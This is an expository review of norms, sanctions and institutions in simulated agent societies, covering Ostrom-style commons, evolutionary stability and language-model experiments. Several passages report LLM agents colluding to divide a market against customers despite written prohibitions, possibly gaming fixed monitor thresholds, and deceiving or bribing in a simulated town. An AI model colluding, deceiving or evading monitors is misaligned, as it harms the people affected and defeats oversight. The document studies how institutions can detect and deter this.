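The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared water, forests and pastures for generations, and drew eight principles from those whose institutions lasted. In 2012, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, translated six of them into formal rules and tested them on simulated agents:

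1. Only members may take from the resource, and the institution checks for outsiders who do.
2. Rules for taking match local conditions. In the simulation, members request an amount and a head agent allocates it.
3. Those affected by the rules help to choose them.
4. Monitors check what members take.
5. Sanctions start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. Members have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes, here an appeal to the head.

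They left out the principles that outside authorities should not challenge the institution and that large systems should consist of smaller ones.

The simulated resource holds up to 10,000 units. There are 100 members and 20 outsiders, and a run lasts up to 500 time steps. A member wants 50 units on average in nine steps out of ten, so total demand is about 4,500 per step. The inflow changes every 50 steps, from below 3,500 in lean periods to above 4,500 in good ones, so members have to take less than they want in lean periods.

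Members vote on the rule for sharing out the resource. They choose between a queue, in which each member in turn gets all it asked for until the supply runs out, and rationing, in which nobody gets more than an equal share. They vote for the queue when the resource is more than about three quarters full, and for rationing otherwise.

Pitt and colleagues ran each combination of principles 100 times. In the first four rows below, all members comply and only outsiders steal. In the remaining rows, half the members may take up to 20 per cent more than their allocation, and 5 per cent of members take the wrong amount by mistake. The last column gives the total agents took over the run, in thousands of units; the theoretical maximum is 2,002.

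| Members | Principles in force | What happened | Total taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | 1 | Resource ran out after about 140 steps | 597 |
| All comply | 1 (few border checks) and 2 | Resource ran out after about 140 steps | 602 |
| All comply | 1 and 2 | A fifth of runs lasted more than twice as long | 780 |
| All comply | 1 to 3 | All runs lasted to the end | 1,993 |
| Half cheat | 1 to 3 | Four fifths ended before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 | 765 |
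| Half cheat | 1 to 4 | Resource rarely ran out, but far more than 50 members were expelled | 1,000 |
| Half cheat | 1 to 5 | Resource never ran out, and many more members stayed | 1,537 |
| Half cheat | 1 to 6 | Resource rarely ran out, and even more members stayed | 1,581 |

When the institution used monitoring without graduated sanctions, the resource survived because expulsions emptied the institution. The gatekeeper expelled members for a first reported offence, even if they had taken too much by mistake. Under the fifth principle, graduated sanctions, offenders lost access for 5, 10 and then 15 steps before expulsion, and could become more compliant when they returned. The head accepted appeals from anyone not reported in the previous 30 steps. This helped members who had made honest mistakes, but it also excused some deliberate cheats, who then had less reason to change, so a few runs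 failed early.

Pitt and colleagues claim more than their results support when they conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for an institution to last. No run failed with the first five principles in force, so the sixth was not necessary for survival. The benefit of voting also has a simpler explanation. Members voted between queue and rationing at every step, whereas without the third principle an outside authority chose by the same process only once every 50 steps. An authority that decided as often might have done just as well. Graduated sanctions reformed offenders partly because the programmers had written agents that could reform. Axelrod's agents, whose boldness was fixed, would have kept cheating until the gatekeeper expelled them.

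The most useful result for designers concerns the price of monitoring. Each check on a member uses 50 units, as much as a typical request. Checking 10 per cent of members therefore uses 500 units per step, about a ninth of total demand. Pitt and colleagues compared this level with lighter monitoring and with none, using the first three principles throughout and no accidental errors:

| Members | No checks on members | 1 per cent checked per step | 10 per cent checked per step |
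|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | All runs lasted | Very few failed | All failed before step 150 |
| Half cheat | All failed before step 160 | Almost 95 per cent failed before step 175, the rest before step 410 | 30 per cent failed before step 175, none later |

The same level of monitoring rescued most of the dishonest societies and ruined every honest one. Unlike Axelrod's agents, an institution stays ready to punish when nobody cheats, but it has to keep spending resources on checks that find nothing. Designers rarely know in advance how many agents will cheat, so an institution needs a way to adjust its monitoring as it learns, which this one lacked.

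### When cooperation harms everyone else

In Ostrom's commons, cooperation benefits the whole community. Firms that agree to keep prices high are cooperating too, but at their customers' expense. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that learning agents can do this without instructions. They let reinforcement learners set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. As Anagnou and Salge recount, the learners kept prices above the competitive level and punished deviations with temporary price wars. In 1,000 runs with identical settings, they settled on different prices depending on the history of their interactions. So the learners had something close to a norm against undercutting, complete with a sanction, that no designer had given them. (The economists Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that some apparent collusion of this kind may come from learners not exploring enough alternatives.)

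Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether an institution could stop language-model agents from colluding. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms each make products A and B. A unit of A costs the first firm 40 to make and a unit of B costs it 50, while the second firm has the opposite costs. The price of each product is

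100 − (total quantity of that product) / 2.

If each firm makes its best response to the other firm, it produces about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If the firms divide the market, each produces 60 units of its cheaper-to-make product and none of the other. Both prices rise to 70, and each firm earns 1,800. Together the firms gain 711, but their customers lose 889, counting both the higher prices and the purchases they no longer make.

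For the firms, this is a social dilemma like those in earlier sections. A firm that breaks the arrangement by making 20 units of its rival's product earns an extra 200 that round and lowers the rival's profit by 600. An agent that stays out of its rival's market is therefore cooperating in the usual sense, but a regulator who wants low prices needs it to enter that market.

### A stated prohibition and an enforced one

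Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, which had no governance, each agent was instructed to maximise its firm's long-run profit. In the second, the prompt also contained a constitution that prohibited collusion, dividing up products and restricting output. The constitution warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored, but it attached no penalty. The third regime replaced the constitution with a public rule graph, which lists the states a firm can be in, such as "active", "warned", "fined" and "suspended", and what moves it from one to another.

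A monitoring program, which does not use a language model, looks for four signs of collusion: firms changing output in step, quantities staying unusually similar across firms, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. After a warning, a firm pays fines of 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Firms can return to good standing by behaving competitively for several rounds.

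Fines deter a firm that cares only about profit if

*p* × *S* ≥ gain from colluding,

where *p* is the chance that the institution acts and *S* is the expected loss if it does. Dividing the market brings each firm an extra 356 per round. A 35 per cent fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so it deters only if the chance of a fine each round is at least 57 per cent. At a 100 per cent fine, a 20 per cent chance is enough.

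The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model or mixed pairs. They could not send each other messages, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits and kept notes. Each regime had 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far specialisation and dominance exceeded the competitive level. A run could count as severe if, for instance, a firm put more than about 84 per cent of its output into one product, compared with 64 per cent under competition. No run was graded 0.

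| Regime | Mild | Moderate | Strong | Severe | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 11.1% | 17.8% | 21.1% | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Constitution in the prompt | 11.1% | 20.0% | 24.4% | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Rule graph with sanctions | 47.8% | 27.8% | 18.9% | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The constitution made little difference overall, and its effect varied between models. The mean grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. The rule graph lowered the mean grade for all six pairings.

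Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that stated prohibitions do not reliably bind agents under pressure to maximise profit. The results fit this conclusion, but the constitution was a weak test of a stated rule. It repeated the instruction to maximise profit and did not specify how much specialisation was too much, although some is normal when costs differ. Each firm under the rule graph received a notice every round with its status, its progress towards recovery and advice to diversify. These clearer and more frequent instructions may explain part of the improvement. A control group that received the same notices but no fines would show how much of it they explain.

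The threat of sanctions was also not enough to prevent violations. The institution acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Even so, almost a quarter of runs ended with strong or severe collusion.

Another problem is that the grades measure how firms divide products between them, not what customers pay. If each firm makes 30 units of each product, the price is 70, the same as when they divide the market completely. Each firm earns 1,500, more than under competition, but the run gets a grade of 0. A run can also be graded "severe" when the price is lower than under competition. In the 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues that this study replicates, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each firm makes 80 units of the product it can make more cheaply, the price is 57.5 and the grade is "severe". The study therefore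 shows that monitored sanctions can break up a division of the market, but not that customers ended up paying less. Profits did fall under the rule graph, but partly because of the fines.

### Errors, hidden violations and the choice of rules

A monitor that accuses more readily catches more violations but also punishes more innocent agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their thresholds to avoid false accusations, accepting that the program would miss some early collusion. They also warn that firms might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. In the commons simulation, monitors always reported accurately, so the many unjust expulsions came only from treating accidents as offences. Monitors that made mistakes would have caused more unjust expulsions.

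Some violations leave no evidence for a monitor to detect. Criado and colleagues describe one in mWater, a simulated market for water rights based on Spanish regulations. Owners must register each transfer within 15 days, but it is up to them to start the process. Suppose owner A sells its right to B for a certain period and neither registers the sale. A then sells the same right to C for an overlapping period, and C registers that sale. The authority approves it because its records show no conflict. The violation is discovered only when C tries to draw water and finds none because B is using it.

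The proposed remedy is a grievance procedure. C files a complaint, and the parties negotiate or go before a jury, which can penalise both A and B. The institution no longer has to observe every transaction, but it does need to know who everyone is, and it needs a victim who notices the harm and can complain. The customers in the Cournot market could do neither, because they exist only as a formula for the price.

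Someone also has to choose the rules, since an institution can enforce harmful ones, just as agents that punish each other can. Outside authorities are not always the best choice. Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, cites studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world that challenge the assumption that governments always manage resources better than users do. But users have a reason to choose good rules only if they bear the consequences. Two firms voting on the rules of their own market would have no reason to ban an arrangement that earns each of them an extra 356 per round.

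Given these difficulties, designers may prefer to block harmful actions outright. In *Emergence World*, a simulated town of language-model agents by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), some tools work only in certain places, and the program rejects calls from anywhere else, whatever the agent reasons or asserts. This is useful with language models because they can reinterpret a written rule or decide that a fine is worth paying. Blocking also doesn't depend on catching the agent afterwards.

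However, designers can block only the actions they foresee and can describe precisely. The agents in that town could also deceive, bribe and buy votes through ordinary conversation, which can't be identified from a specific tool call. To find such cases, Akkil and colleagues had a language model search the logs and then checked what it flagged against other records, such as the actual balance of an agent that claimed to have no credits. Blocking conversation would have prevented these violations, but also most honest cooperation. Similarly, a regulator in the Cournot market could make it impossible for a firm to put more than 70 per cent of its output into one product, which would prevent the firms from dividing the market completely. They could still make 30 units of each product and charge customers the same price of 70.

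## Whether norms survive imitation, learning and selection

In the food model, norm-followers living among cheaters finished with less than half the cheaters' strength. They kept following the norm because their rules were fixed. Agents that copy successful neighbours, learn from their own rewards, or leave offspring in proportion to their success would probably have abandoned it. For a norm to survive among such agents, it has to benefit each follower enough that they keep following it, and a norm that is good for the society as a whole may not do that.

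### How a population changes

Evolutionary game theory describes a population by the share of agents that use each strategy. Agents meet in random pairs, and a strategy's fitness is the average payoff of the agents that use it. Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, use a version in which the shares change from one generation to the next by the replicator equation:

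new share = old share + old share × (fitness of the strategy − average fitness)

In the replicator equation, strategies that do better than average become more common, and those that do worse become rarer. The equation can describe reproduction, where successful agents have more offspring, or imitation, where agents switch to strategies that seem to work for others.

The biologist John Maynard Smith applied this kind of analysis to the Hawk–Dove game, in which two agents compete for a resource worth *V*. Hawks fight until they win or get injured, and an injury costs them *C*. Doves share with each other and back down from hawks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning or being injured, so each earns (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. With *V* = 1 and *C* = 2, the payoffs are:

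| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | −0.5 | 1 |
| Dove earns | 0 | 0.5 |

Doves in effect follow a norm against fighting, and a society of doves earns 0.5 per agent. Suppose 10 per cent of the agents become hawks. A hawk then has a fitness of 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.85, and a dove has 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The average is 0.49, so the hawks' share grows to 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.85 − 0.49) = 0.136. Repeating the calculation gives:

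| Generation | Hawks | Hawk's fitness | Dove's fitness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 13.6% | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 17.9% | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 22.6% | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 27.4% | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 31.9% | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 45.3% | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Eventually | 50.0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Hawks lose their advantage as they meet each other more often, and the population settles at half hawks and half doves. Half the agents still follow the norm, but everyone earns half as much as in a society of doves. If injuries are less serious, with *C* = 0.5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A hawk then earns 0.25 against another hawk, while a dove earns 0 against a hawk, so hawks take over and the norm disappears.

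A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, no small group of deviants can displace it. Against each alternative, it has to meet one of two conditions:

- Followers of the norm earn more against each other than a deviant earns against them.
- Followers and deviants earn the same against followers, but followers earn more against deviants than deviants earn against each other.

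The first condition is usually decisive because deviants are rare at first and almost always meet followers. The second breaks ties. Doves fail the first condition because a hawk among doves earns 1, while a dove earns 0.5. With *C* = 2, hawks also fail it because a dove among hawks earns 0, while a hawk earns −0.5.

Vengefulness drifted in Axelrod's metanorms game. While nobody defected, it met neither condition, because punishers and non-punishers earned the same no matter which agents they interacted with.

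Agents that respect ownership can do better than either hawks or doves. Maynard Smith also considered agents that fight for what they own and back down from other owners. Two agents with this rule never fight, and if each is the owner in half its encounters, each earns 0.5 on average. A hawk among them wins when it is the owner and fights when it isn't, so it averages (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. A dove also averages 0.25. Respect for ownership is therefore stable here, and agents earn as much as in a society of doves. This stability depends on owners being willing and able to fight back, whereas in the food model a stronger attacker could always take an owner's food.

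### Designing for stability

Morales and colleagues used the replicator equation to search for norms that agents would want to keep. Their simulated cars cross a junction of two roads on a 7-by-7 grid. Each car sees four squares in front of it, and can go or stop. The program starts without any norms and repeats four steps:

1. **Find the conflicts.** When cars collide, the program records the situation just before the collision as a game, with a role for each car involved.
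2. **Try rival norms.** For a collision between a car on the left and one on the right, it creates four norms: never give way, give way to the right, give way to the left, and always give way. It assigns each norm to a quarter of the cars.
3. **Measure payoffs.** It records how well each combination of norms works out, giving recent results more weight.
4. **Replicate.** It changes each norm's share by the replicator equation.

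It stops when the shares have stayed the same for 30 rounds of 200 time steps each. Cars always obey the norm they currently hold, but they can switch to another.

In the main experiment, a car gets 0 for a collision, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for driving on safely. Suppose all cars give way to the right, so that the car on the left stops. A single car that switches to another norm would earn:

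| Norm of the single car | As the car on the left | As the car on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way to the right | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Always give way | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Never give way | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Give way to the left | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

No car would gain by switching strategy, so the norm is stable. Giving way to the left is stable for the same reason. If cars could only choose between always and never giving way, the population would end up mixed, like the hawks and doves. Morales and colleagues put this mixture at half and half, though the rewards above imply that 30 per cent would never give way. Norms that assign different actions to different roles, such as owner and intruder or left and right, avoid the waste of a mixed population.

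In 1,000 simulations, the program took 54 rounds on average to settle and found 64 different games. Where only one car needed to stop, the cars adopted a norm of giving way to the right in 49 per cent of cases and to the left in 51 per cent. Where both had to stop, for instance in front of an earlier crash, they always adopted a norm that both stop. In a traffic jam they always learned to wait.

The results were less uniform when a car was following another that might or might not stop. In 90 per cent of these cases the cars settled on keeping a safe distance, and in the rest they took the risk of not doing so. The paper's table reverses these figures, but its discussion of collisions fits the ones in its text. Driving on is worth more than stopping whenever the car in front stops less than 30 per cent of the time, so some risky driving is stable.

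Morales and colleagues then varied the reward for stopping safely:

| Reward for stopping safely | What the cars settled on | Collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never giving way | None |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Stopping in some games but not in others | Up to 80% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | The best norm in every two-car game, and usually a safe distance | Up to 93% |
| 1 | Always giving way | All |

With a reward of 1, cars lose nothing by waiting, so they stand still at the junction indefinitely. The norm is stable and prevents every collision, so a designer who measured only collisions would have picked it as the best result.

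To test stability directly, the researchers started 100 simulations in which every car used the same norm set, one that the program had found. In each of 400 rounds, they added cars with randomly chosen alternative norms. In one simulation, they introduced 2,500 different alternative sets in the first 200 rounds. The original set's share of cars occasionally fell when many alternatives arrived at once, but recovered within a few rounds. All 100 simulations ended with every car using the original set.

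Designers can therefore aim for stability and test for it before they release any agents. But the result holds only for the incentives in the simulation, which favoured compliance because a car that ignored the norm usually crashed. The same method would discard the norm "contribute your tokens" in the public goods game, unless an institution fined free-riders more than they gain. Morales and colleagues say that their method cannot find norms for a collective goal that individual agents don't share, and they planned to add sanctions to address this.

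### Norms in agents that have offspring

Traffic norms reward those who follow them. Paolucci and Conte (1999), in *Reproduction of Normative Agents*, studied a harder case, the food-and-ownership model. They compared how well norm-followers and strategic agents reproduced under different conditions, such as when agents exchanged gossip about cheaters. They concluded that acting to benefit others can be an evolutionary advantage, and questioned the common assumption that agents are egoists and that anything good in a society must come from interaction or institutions.

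The advantage depends on what agents pass on besides the norm. Squazzoni reports that in Conte and Paolucci's later book, the norm was not evolutionarily stable when offspring did not inherit their parents' knowledge of reputations. A newborn norm-follower that presumes everyone innocent probably has to be robbed or warned before it can protect itself, while a newborn cheater doesn't need to know anyone's reputation. So a designer who replaces old agents with new ones should copy the old agents' knowledge of reputations along with the norm.

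In *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, Spronck and Berendsen (2009) tested whether ethical behaviour would evolve without any designed norm. They placed 200 agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Each agent loses 10 units of health per round and lives for at most 100 rounds. It has five to seven rules that determine when it wanders, forages, steals 25 units from another agent, or shares a quarter of its health with one. For example, an agent might have a rule to share if the closest agent is younger than 10 rounds.

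Agents that are at least 18 rounds old and have at least 50 units of health can mate. Each parent gives the child a quarter of its health, and the child gets a random mixture of their rules with occasional mutations. Every run lasted 20,000 rounds. Spronck and Berendsen averaged the actions of adult agents over the last 5,000 rounds of 20 runs, or of the 20 runs that survived in the third version:

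| Version | Forage | Steal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agents | 53.6% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| Weak children, parents feed them by instinct | 69.5% | 29.3% | 0.8% |
| Weak children, no instinct, stealing impossible, 900 agents at the start | 82.1% | – | 15.5% |
| Agents remember who stole and who shared | 62.4% | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| Public reputation that can rise and fall | 62.3% | 35.0% | 0.2% |
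| One act of sharing gives a good name for life | 55.7% | 37.8% | 3.7% |
| One theft gives a bad name for life | 70.3% | 20.0% | 0.2% |

Basic agents steal almost as often as they forage. The society is stable because it has enough foragers to feed the thieves. An agent that shares loses health and gets nothing back. Giving the agents more food increased stealing but did not lead to sharing.

In the first version with weak children, who needed help to survive, parents could recognise their offspring. All 20 societies still died out within 150 rounds, partly because thieves preyed on the children. Adding an instinct to feed the children kept societies alive, but the agents still hardly ever evolved rules for sharing, because the instinct had removed the need for them.

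Substantial sharing evolved only after the researchers removed the instinct, made stealing impossible and filled every square with an agent at the start. Even then, only 20 of 2,000 societies survived. The 15.5 per cent is an average over those 20 societies, in which parents shared with their children. So a society under these conditions needs parents that share, but selection seldom produces them in time.

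When a single theft gave an agent a permanent bad reputation, others evolved rules for stealing from it, so thieves often died before they could mate. This version reduced theft more than any other in which theft was possible. A permanent good reputation slightly increased sharing, though the amount varied greatly between runs. It did not reduce theft any further, perhaps because an agent that had shared once could steal without losing its good reputation.

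Spronck and Berendsen's results support the claim that selection can favour sharing in a few carefully arranged worlds. This is weaker than their own conclusion, that the results lend some credibility to the theory that morality is a product of natural selection. They say themselves that the evolved societies were mostly egoistic.

### Learners with different moral rewards

Reinforcement learners change their behaviour within their own lifetimes. A moral term in a learner's reward can keep a norm rewarding to follow, but the outcome also depends on what its partners have learned to value. In *Modeling moral choices in social dilemmas with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), cited in the review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi gave learners rewards modelled on several moral theories and had them play repeated games in pairs.

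A utilitarian learner's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. A deontological learner, which judges actions by duty, loses reward if it defects against a partner that cooperated last time. A virtue-based learner gets a reward for a quality such as kindness (cooperating) or equality (equal payoffs).

Much of what happens in such pairs follows from the rewards themselves. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the best replies are:

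| Learner | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defect (3 against 1) | Defect (−2 against −3) |
| Utilitarian | Cooperate (total of 2 against 0) | Cooperate (total of 0 against −4) |
| Deontological | Cooperate | Either |
| Virtue: kindness | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Virtue: equality | Cooperate | Defect |

A selfish learner can therefore exploit utilitarian and kind partners indefinitely. These partners lose 3 each time, but their rewards give them no reason to stop cooperating. The deontological learner has no duty to a defector and no reason to retaliate, so it may or may not protect itself. The learner that values equality does protect itself, but two such learners may settle on mutual defection, which is perfectly equal but gives each of them −2.

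Learning doesn't remove the norm in these agents. But if a designer kept only the agents with the highest game payoffs, the utilitarian and kind agents would be eliminated first whenever selfish agents were common.

In 2024, the same three researchers studied populations whose members had different moral rewards and could choose their partners. They found that some kinds of moral agents could steer selfish ones towards cooperation. Being able to choose partners gives a selfish learner a reason to cooperate, as long as others avoid it when it defects. Unconditionally kind agents provide this incentive only if they are selective about their partners.

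### Language models that advise their successors

A language-model agent can pass on a norm by explaining it. Vallinder and Hughes tested this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) with 12 agents running on the same model. Each agent wrote its strategy in ordinary language and started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the program paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. Donors became recipients in the next round. Before deciding, a donor saw its own strategy, both agents' resources and information about the recipient's reputation.

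The agents would finish with 120 units in total if nobody gave anything, and 368,640 if every donor gave everything it had. In the second case, the recipients of the last round would hold all the units. To keep the luck of being a recipient in the last round from deciding who survived, Vallinder and Hughes ran the game twice per generation, so that every agent had that role once. The half of the agents with the best average scores then survived. New agents replaced the rest and wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice and scores.

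This kind of selection discourages giving, because a donor loses each unit it gives while the recipient, a rival for survival, gains two. The agents' prompt included an instruction to maximise their own final total and a statement that only the best half would survive. Generosity could spread only if agents refused to help those who did not give.

The results over ten generations, as Anagnou and Salge summarise them, differed by model:

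| Model | Cooperation over the generations | With the option of costly punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose | Punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher |
| GPT-4o | Declined | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Often collapsed | Punished too much and lost resources |

These models date from 2024, so their ranking is now of historical interest. The experiment still shows that how a population responds to selection depends on which model writes its strategies, even under identical rules. Runs of the same model also ended differently, which Vallinder and Hughes attribute to small initial differences.

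It is hard to tell how much of the change came from selection. In the replicator equation, agents copy a strategy exactly. Here a model writes a new strategy based on some advice, and each rewriting could make strategies more generous or more suspicious regardless of which agents survived. Runs in which a random half of the agents survives would separate the effect of rewriting from that of selection.

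Anagnou and Salge object that the experimenters set the payoffs and the goal, so the outcomes follow largely from the payoff structure. This is a fair objection to using the results as evidence of what language models value. But under the same payoffs, cooperation rose in one model and fell in another, so differences between the models also affected the outcomes.

Under selection, agents can also end up punishing those who enforce the norm. In Horiguchi and colleagues' version of Axelrod's game, successful strategies gained a larger share of the next generation. When the prompts made agents very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated in two of the ten runs, and those who punished cheating were themselves punished. Horiguchi and colleagues attribute this to other agents regarding the punishment as disruptive.

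Even without selection, a population of identical models may drift towards what the model already prefers. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Ashery and colleagues (2025) in which 24 agents met in random pairs and each picked one of ten names. A match earned both agents 100 points, and a mismatch lost them 50. Every population eventually agreed on a name. The name varied from run to run, but some names won more often than others, even though individual agents showed no such bias.

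In a follow-up with two words to choose from, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that larger populations were more predictable. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about ten thousand depending on the model and the words, every population that agreed chose the same word. For the large populations, they replaced the language models with simple programs that used the models' measured probabilities. In some cases the other word would also have been stable if everyone had started with it, but populations never reached it through interaction. The Q-learners in Anastassacos and colleagues' study had the same difficulty with stern judging and did not reach cooperation by themselves. A designer may therefore have to start a society with the norm already in place, because agents won't necessarily find a norm even if it would be stable.

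### Four moral types in a hunter-gatherer society

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, let agents with different moral instructions compete for survival. The agents, which run on GPT-5 mini, gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, fight, rob and have children. Hunting brings more food than gathering but is dangerous, and works better in groups. Each run starts with two agents of each of four types:

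- **Universal** agents help everyone and harm no one, even when exploited.
- **Reciprocal** agents help those who treat others in the same way.
- **Kin-focused** agents help only their family.
- **Selfish** agents help nobody. They want children but don't look after them.

Children inherit their parents' type without change. Zhou and colleagues counted a type as surviving if at least one of its members was alive at step 80, so several types could survive in the same run:

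| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All runs | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents accepted help from universal ones and used the surplus for their own children. Once a family was large enough, it could support itself. When this setting was repeated with two other models, the kin-focused type again won most often, in seven of eight runs with Qwen 3.5 and five of eight with Kimi K2.5.

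Kin-focused agents did badly when food or time to talk was short. Agents became more careful about whom they worked with, and those with less time to talk could not get the firm commitments that kin-focused agents wanted before a hunt. Reciprocal agents could identify each other and hunt together with little negotiation.

When types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative agent for a selfish one. Universal agents didn't have this problem, since they helped everyone and gave others no reason to suspect them. Zhou and colleagues call the time and mistakes involved in assessing others the cost of moral judgment. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked each other first because they recognised one another as rivals.

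Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality had the most stable outcomes and that selection strongly disfavoured selfishness in every setting. The survival counts only partly support this. With plenty of food, reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones, and under scarcity selfish agents outlasted kin-focused ones. With two founders per type and four runs in most settings, a difference of one run means little. The clearest result is for kin-focused agents, which survived in six of eight runs under easy conditions but in none of the eight runs with scarce food or less talk.

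The experimenters' definition of selfishness also put selfish agents at a disadvantage, which explains part of their failure. Children start with very little health and typically need food from their parents, but selfish parents, by definition, never feed them. An agent that cared only about spreading its own line would feed its children, as the kin-focused agents do.

The agents mostly followed their instructions. GPT-5 correctly guessed an agent's moral type from the record of its behaviour 89 per cent of the time. This fell to 78 per cent for agents without long-term memory, and to 67 per cent for a simple agent without any of the added modules. One of those modules had each agent check before acting whether its response fit its moral type. Agents could not change their type, so Zhou and colleagues tested whether lines of agents with a fixed norm outlive others. They did not test whether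 an agent keeps its norm when it sees others doing better without it.

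## Scarcity and private gain as pressures on built-in norms

An agent whose values never change can still act against them. It may steal because it is starving, or because there is a lot to gain. To measure how much pressure a norm can withstand, an experimenter has to hold the norm constant, raise the pressure in steps, and count the violations at each step. Scarcity and temptation need separate tests because scarcity puts a compliant agent at risk, while temptation can work on an agent that already has plenty.

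A designer can use a reinforcement learner's rewards and penalties to calculate how much pressure will make it break a norm, as with the hungry agent earlier. A language-model agent has no such numbers to look up, so experimenters have to test it at several levels of pressure.

### Restraint and foresight at a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a commons game for language-model agents that many later experiments build on. Its lake works like the one in the earlier fishing example, but has five agents and up to 100 tons of fish, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. The agents privately decide how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish never recover.

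A run counts as a success if the lake lasts 12 months. Piatti and colleagues also told the same arithmetic as a story about sheep on a pasture and as one about factories polluting a river, and ran each model five times per story:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen 110B | 20% | 4.5 |
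| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

These failures don't show that agents broke a norm, because their instructions contained none and were worded to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. Most models seem to have lacked foresight more than restraint. When tested alone, they chose a sustainable catch at most 30 per cent of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time between models.

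People often judge an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it, which moral psychologists call universalisation. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and supplied the correct amount. The resource then lasted four months longer on average, but the agents had received the calculated limit along with the moral idea. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses GovSim to test a different coordination method, omits the sentence because it gives agents the reasoning they are supposed to do themselves. Telling agents the limit without mentioning everyone else would show how much the moral idea adds.

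Piatti and colleagues also tested whether agents would continue to show restraint after a selfish newcomer arrived. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on how to share before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of successful runs fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and reduced it after the others talked to it.

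All the models in the table are long out of date. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports results for newer models in GovSim-style games. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano succeeded in all five runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in four. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents shared equally and never took too much, but they were overcautious, with an efficiency of 70 per cent against 98 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Both GPT-5.4 models failed every run of two other games in the study, so success in one version of the commons does not guarantee success in another.

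GPT-5 also succeeded in every run of a plain commons game in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026). But so did the smaller GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, which had failed in nearly half of its GovSim runs. The 2026 game was probably easier than GovSim, since the group's total payoff was highest if nobody took anything.

### Scarce and plentiful supplies

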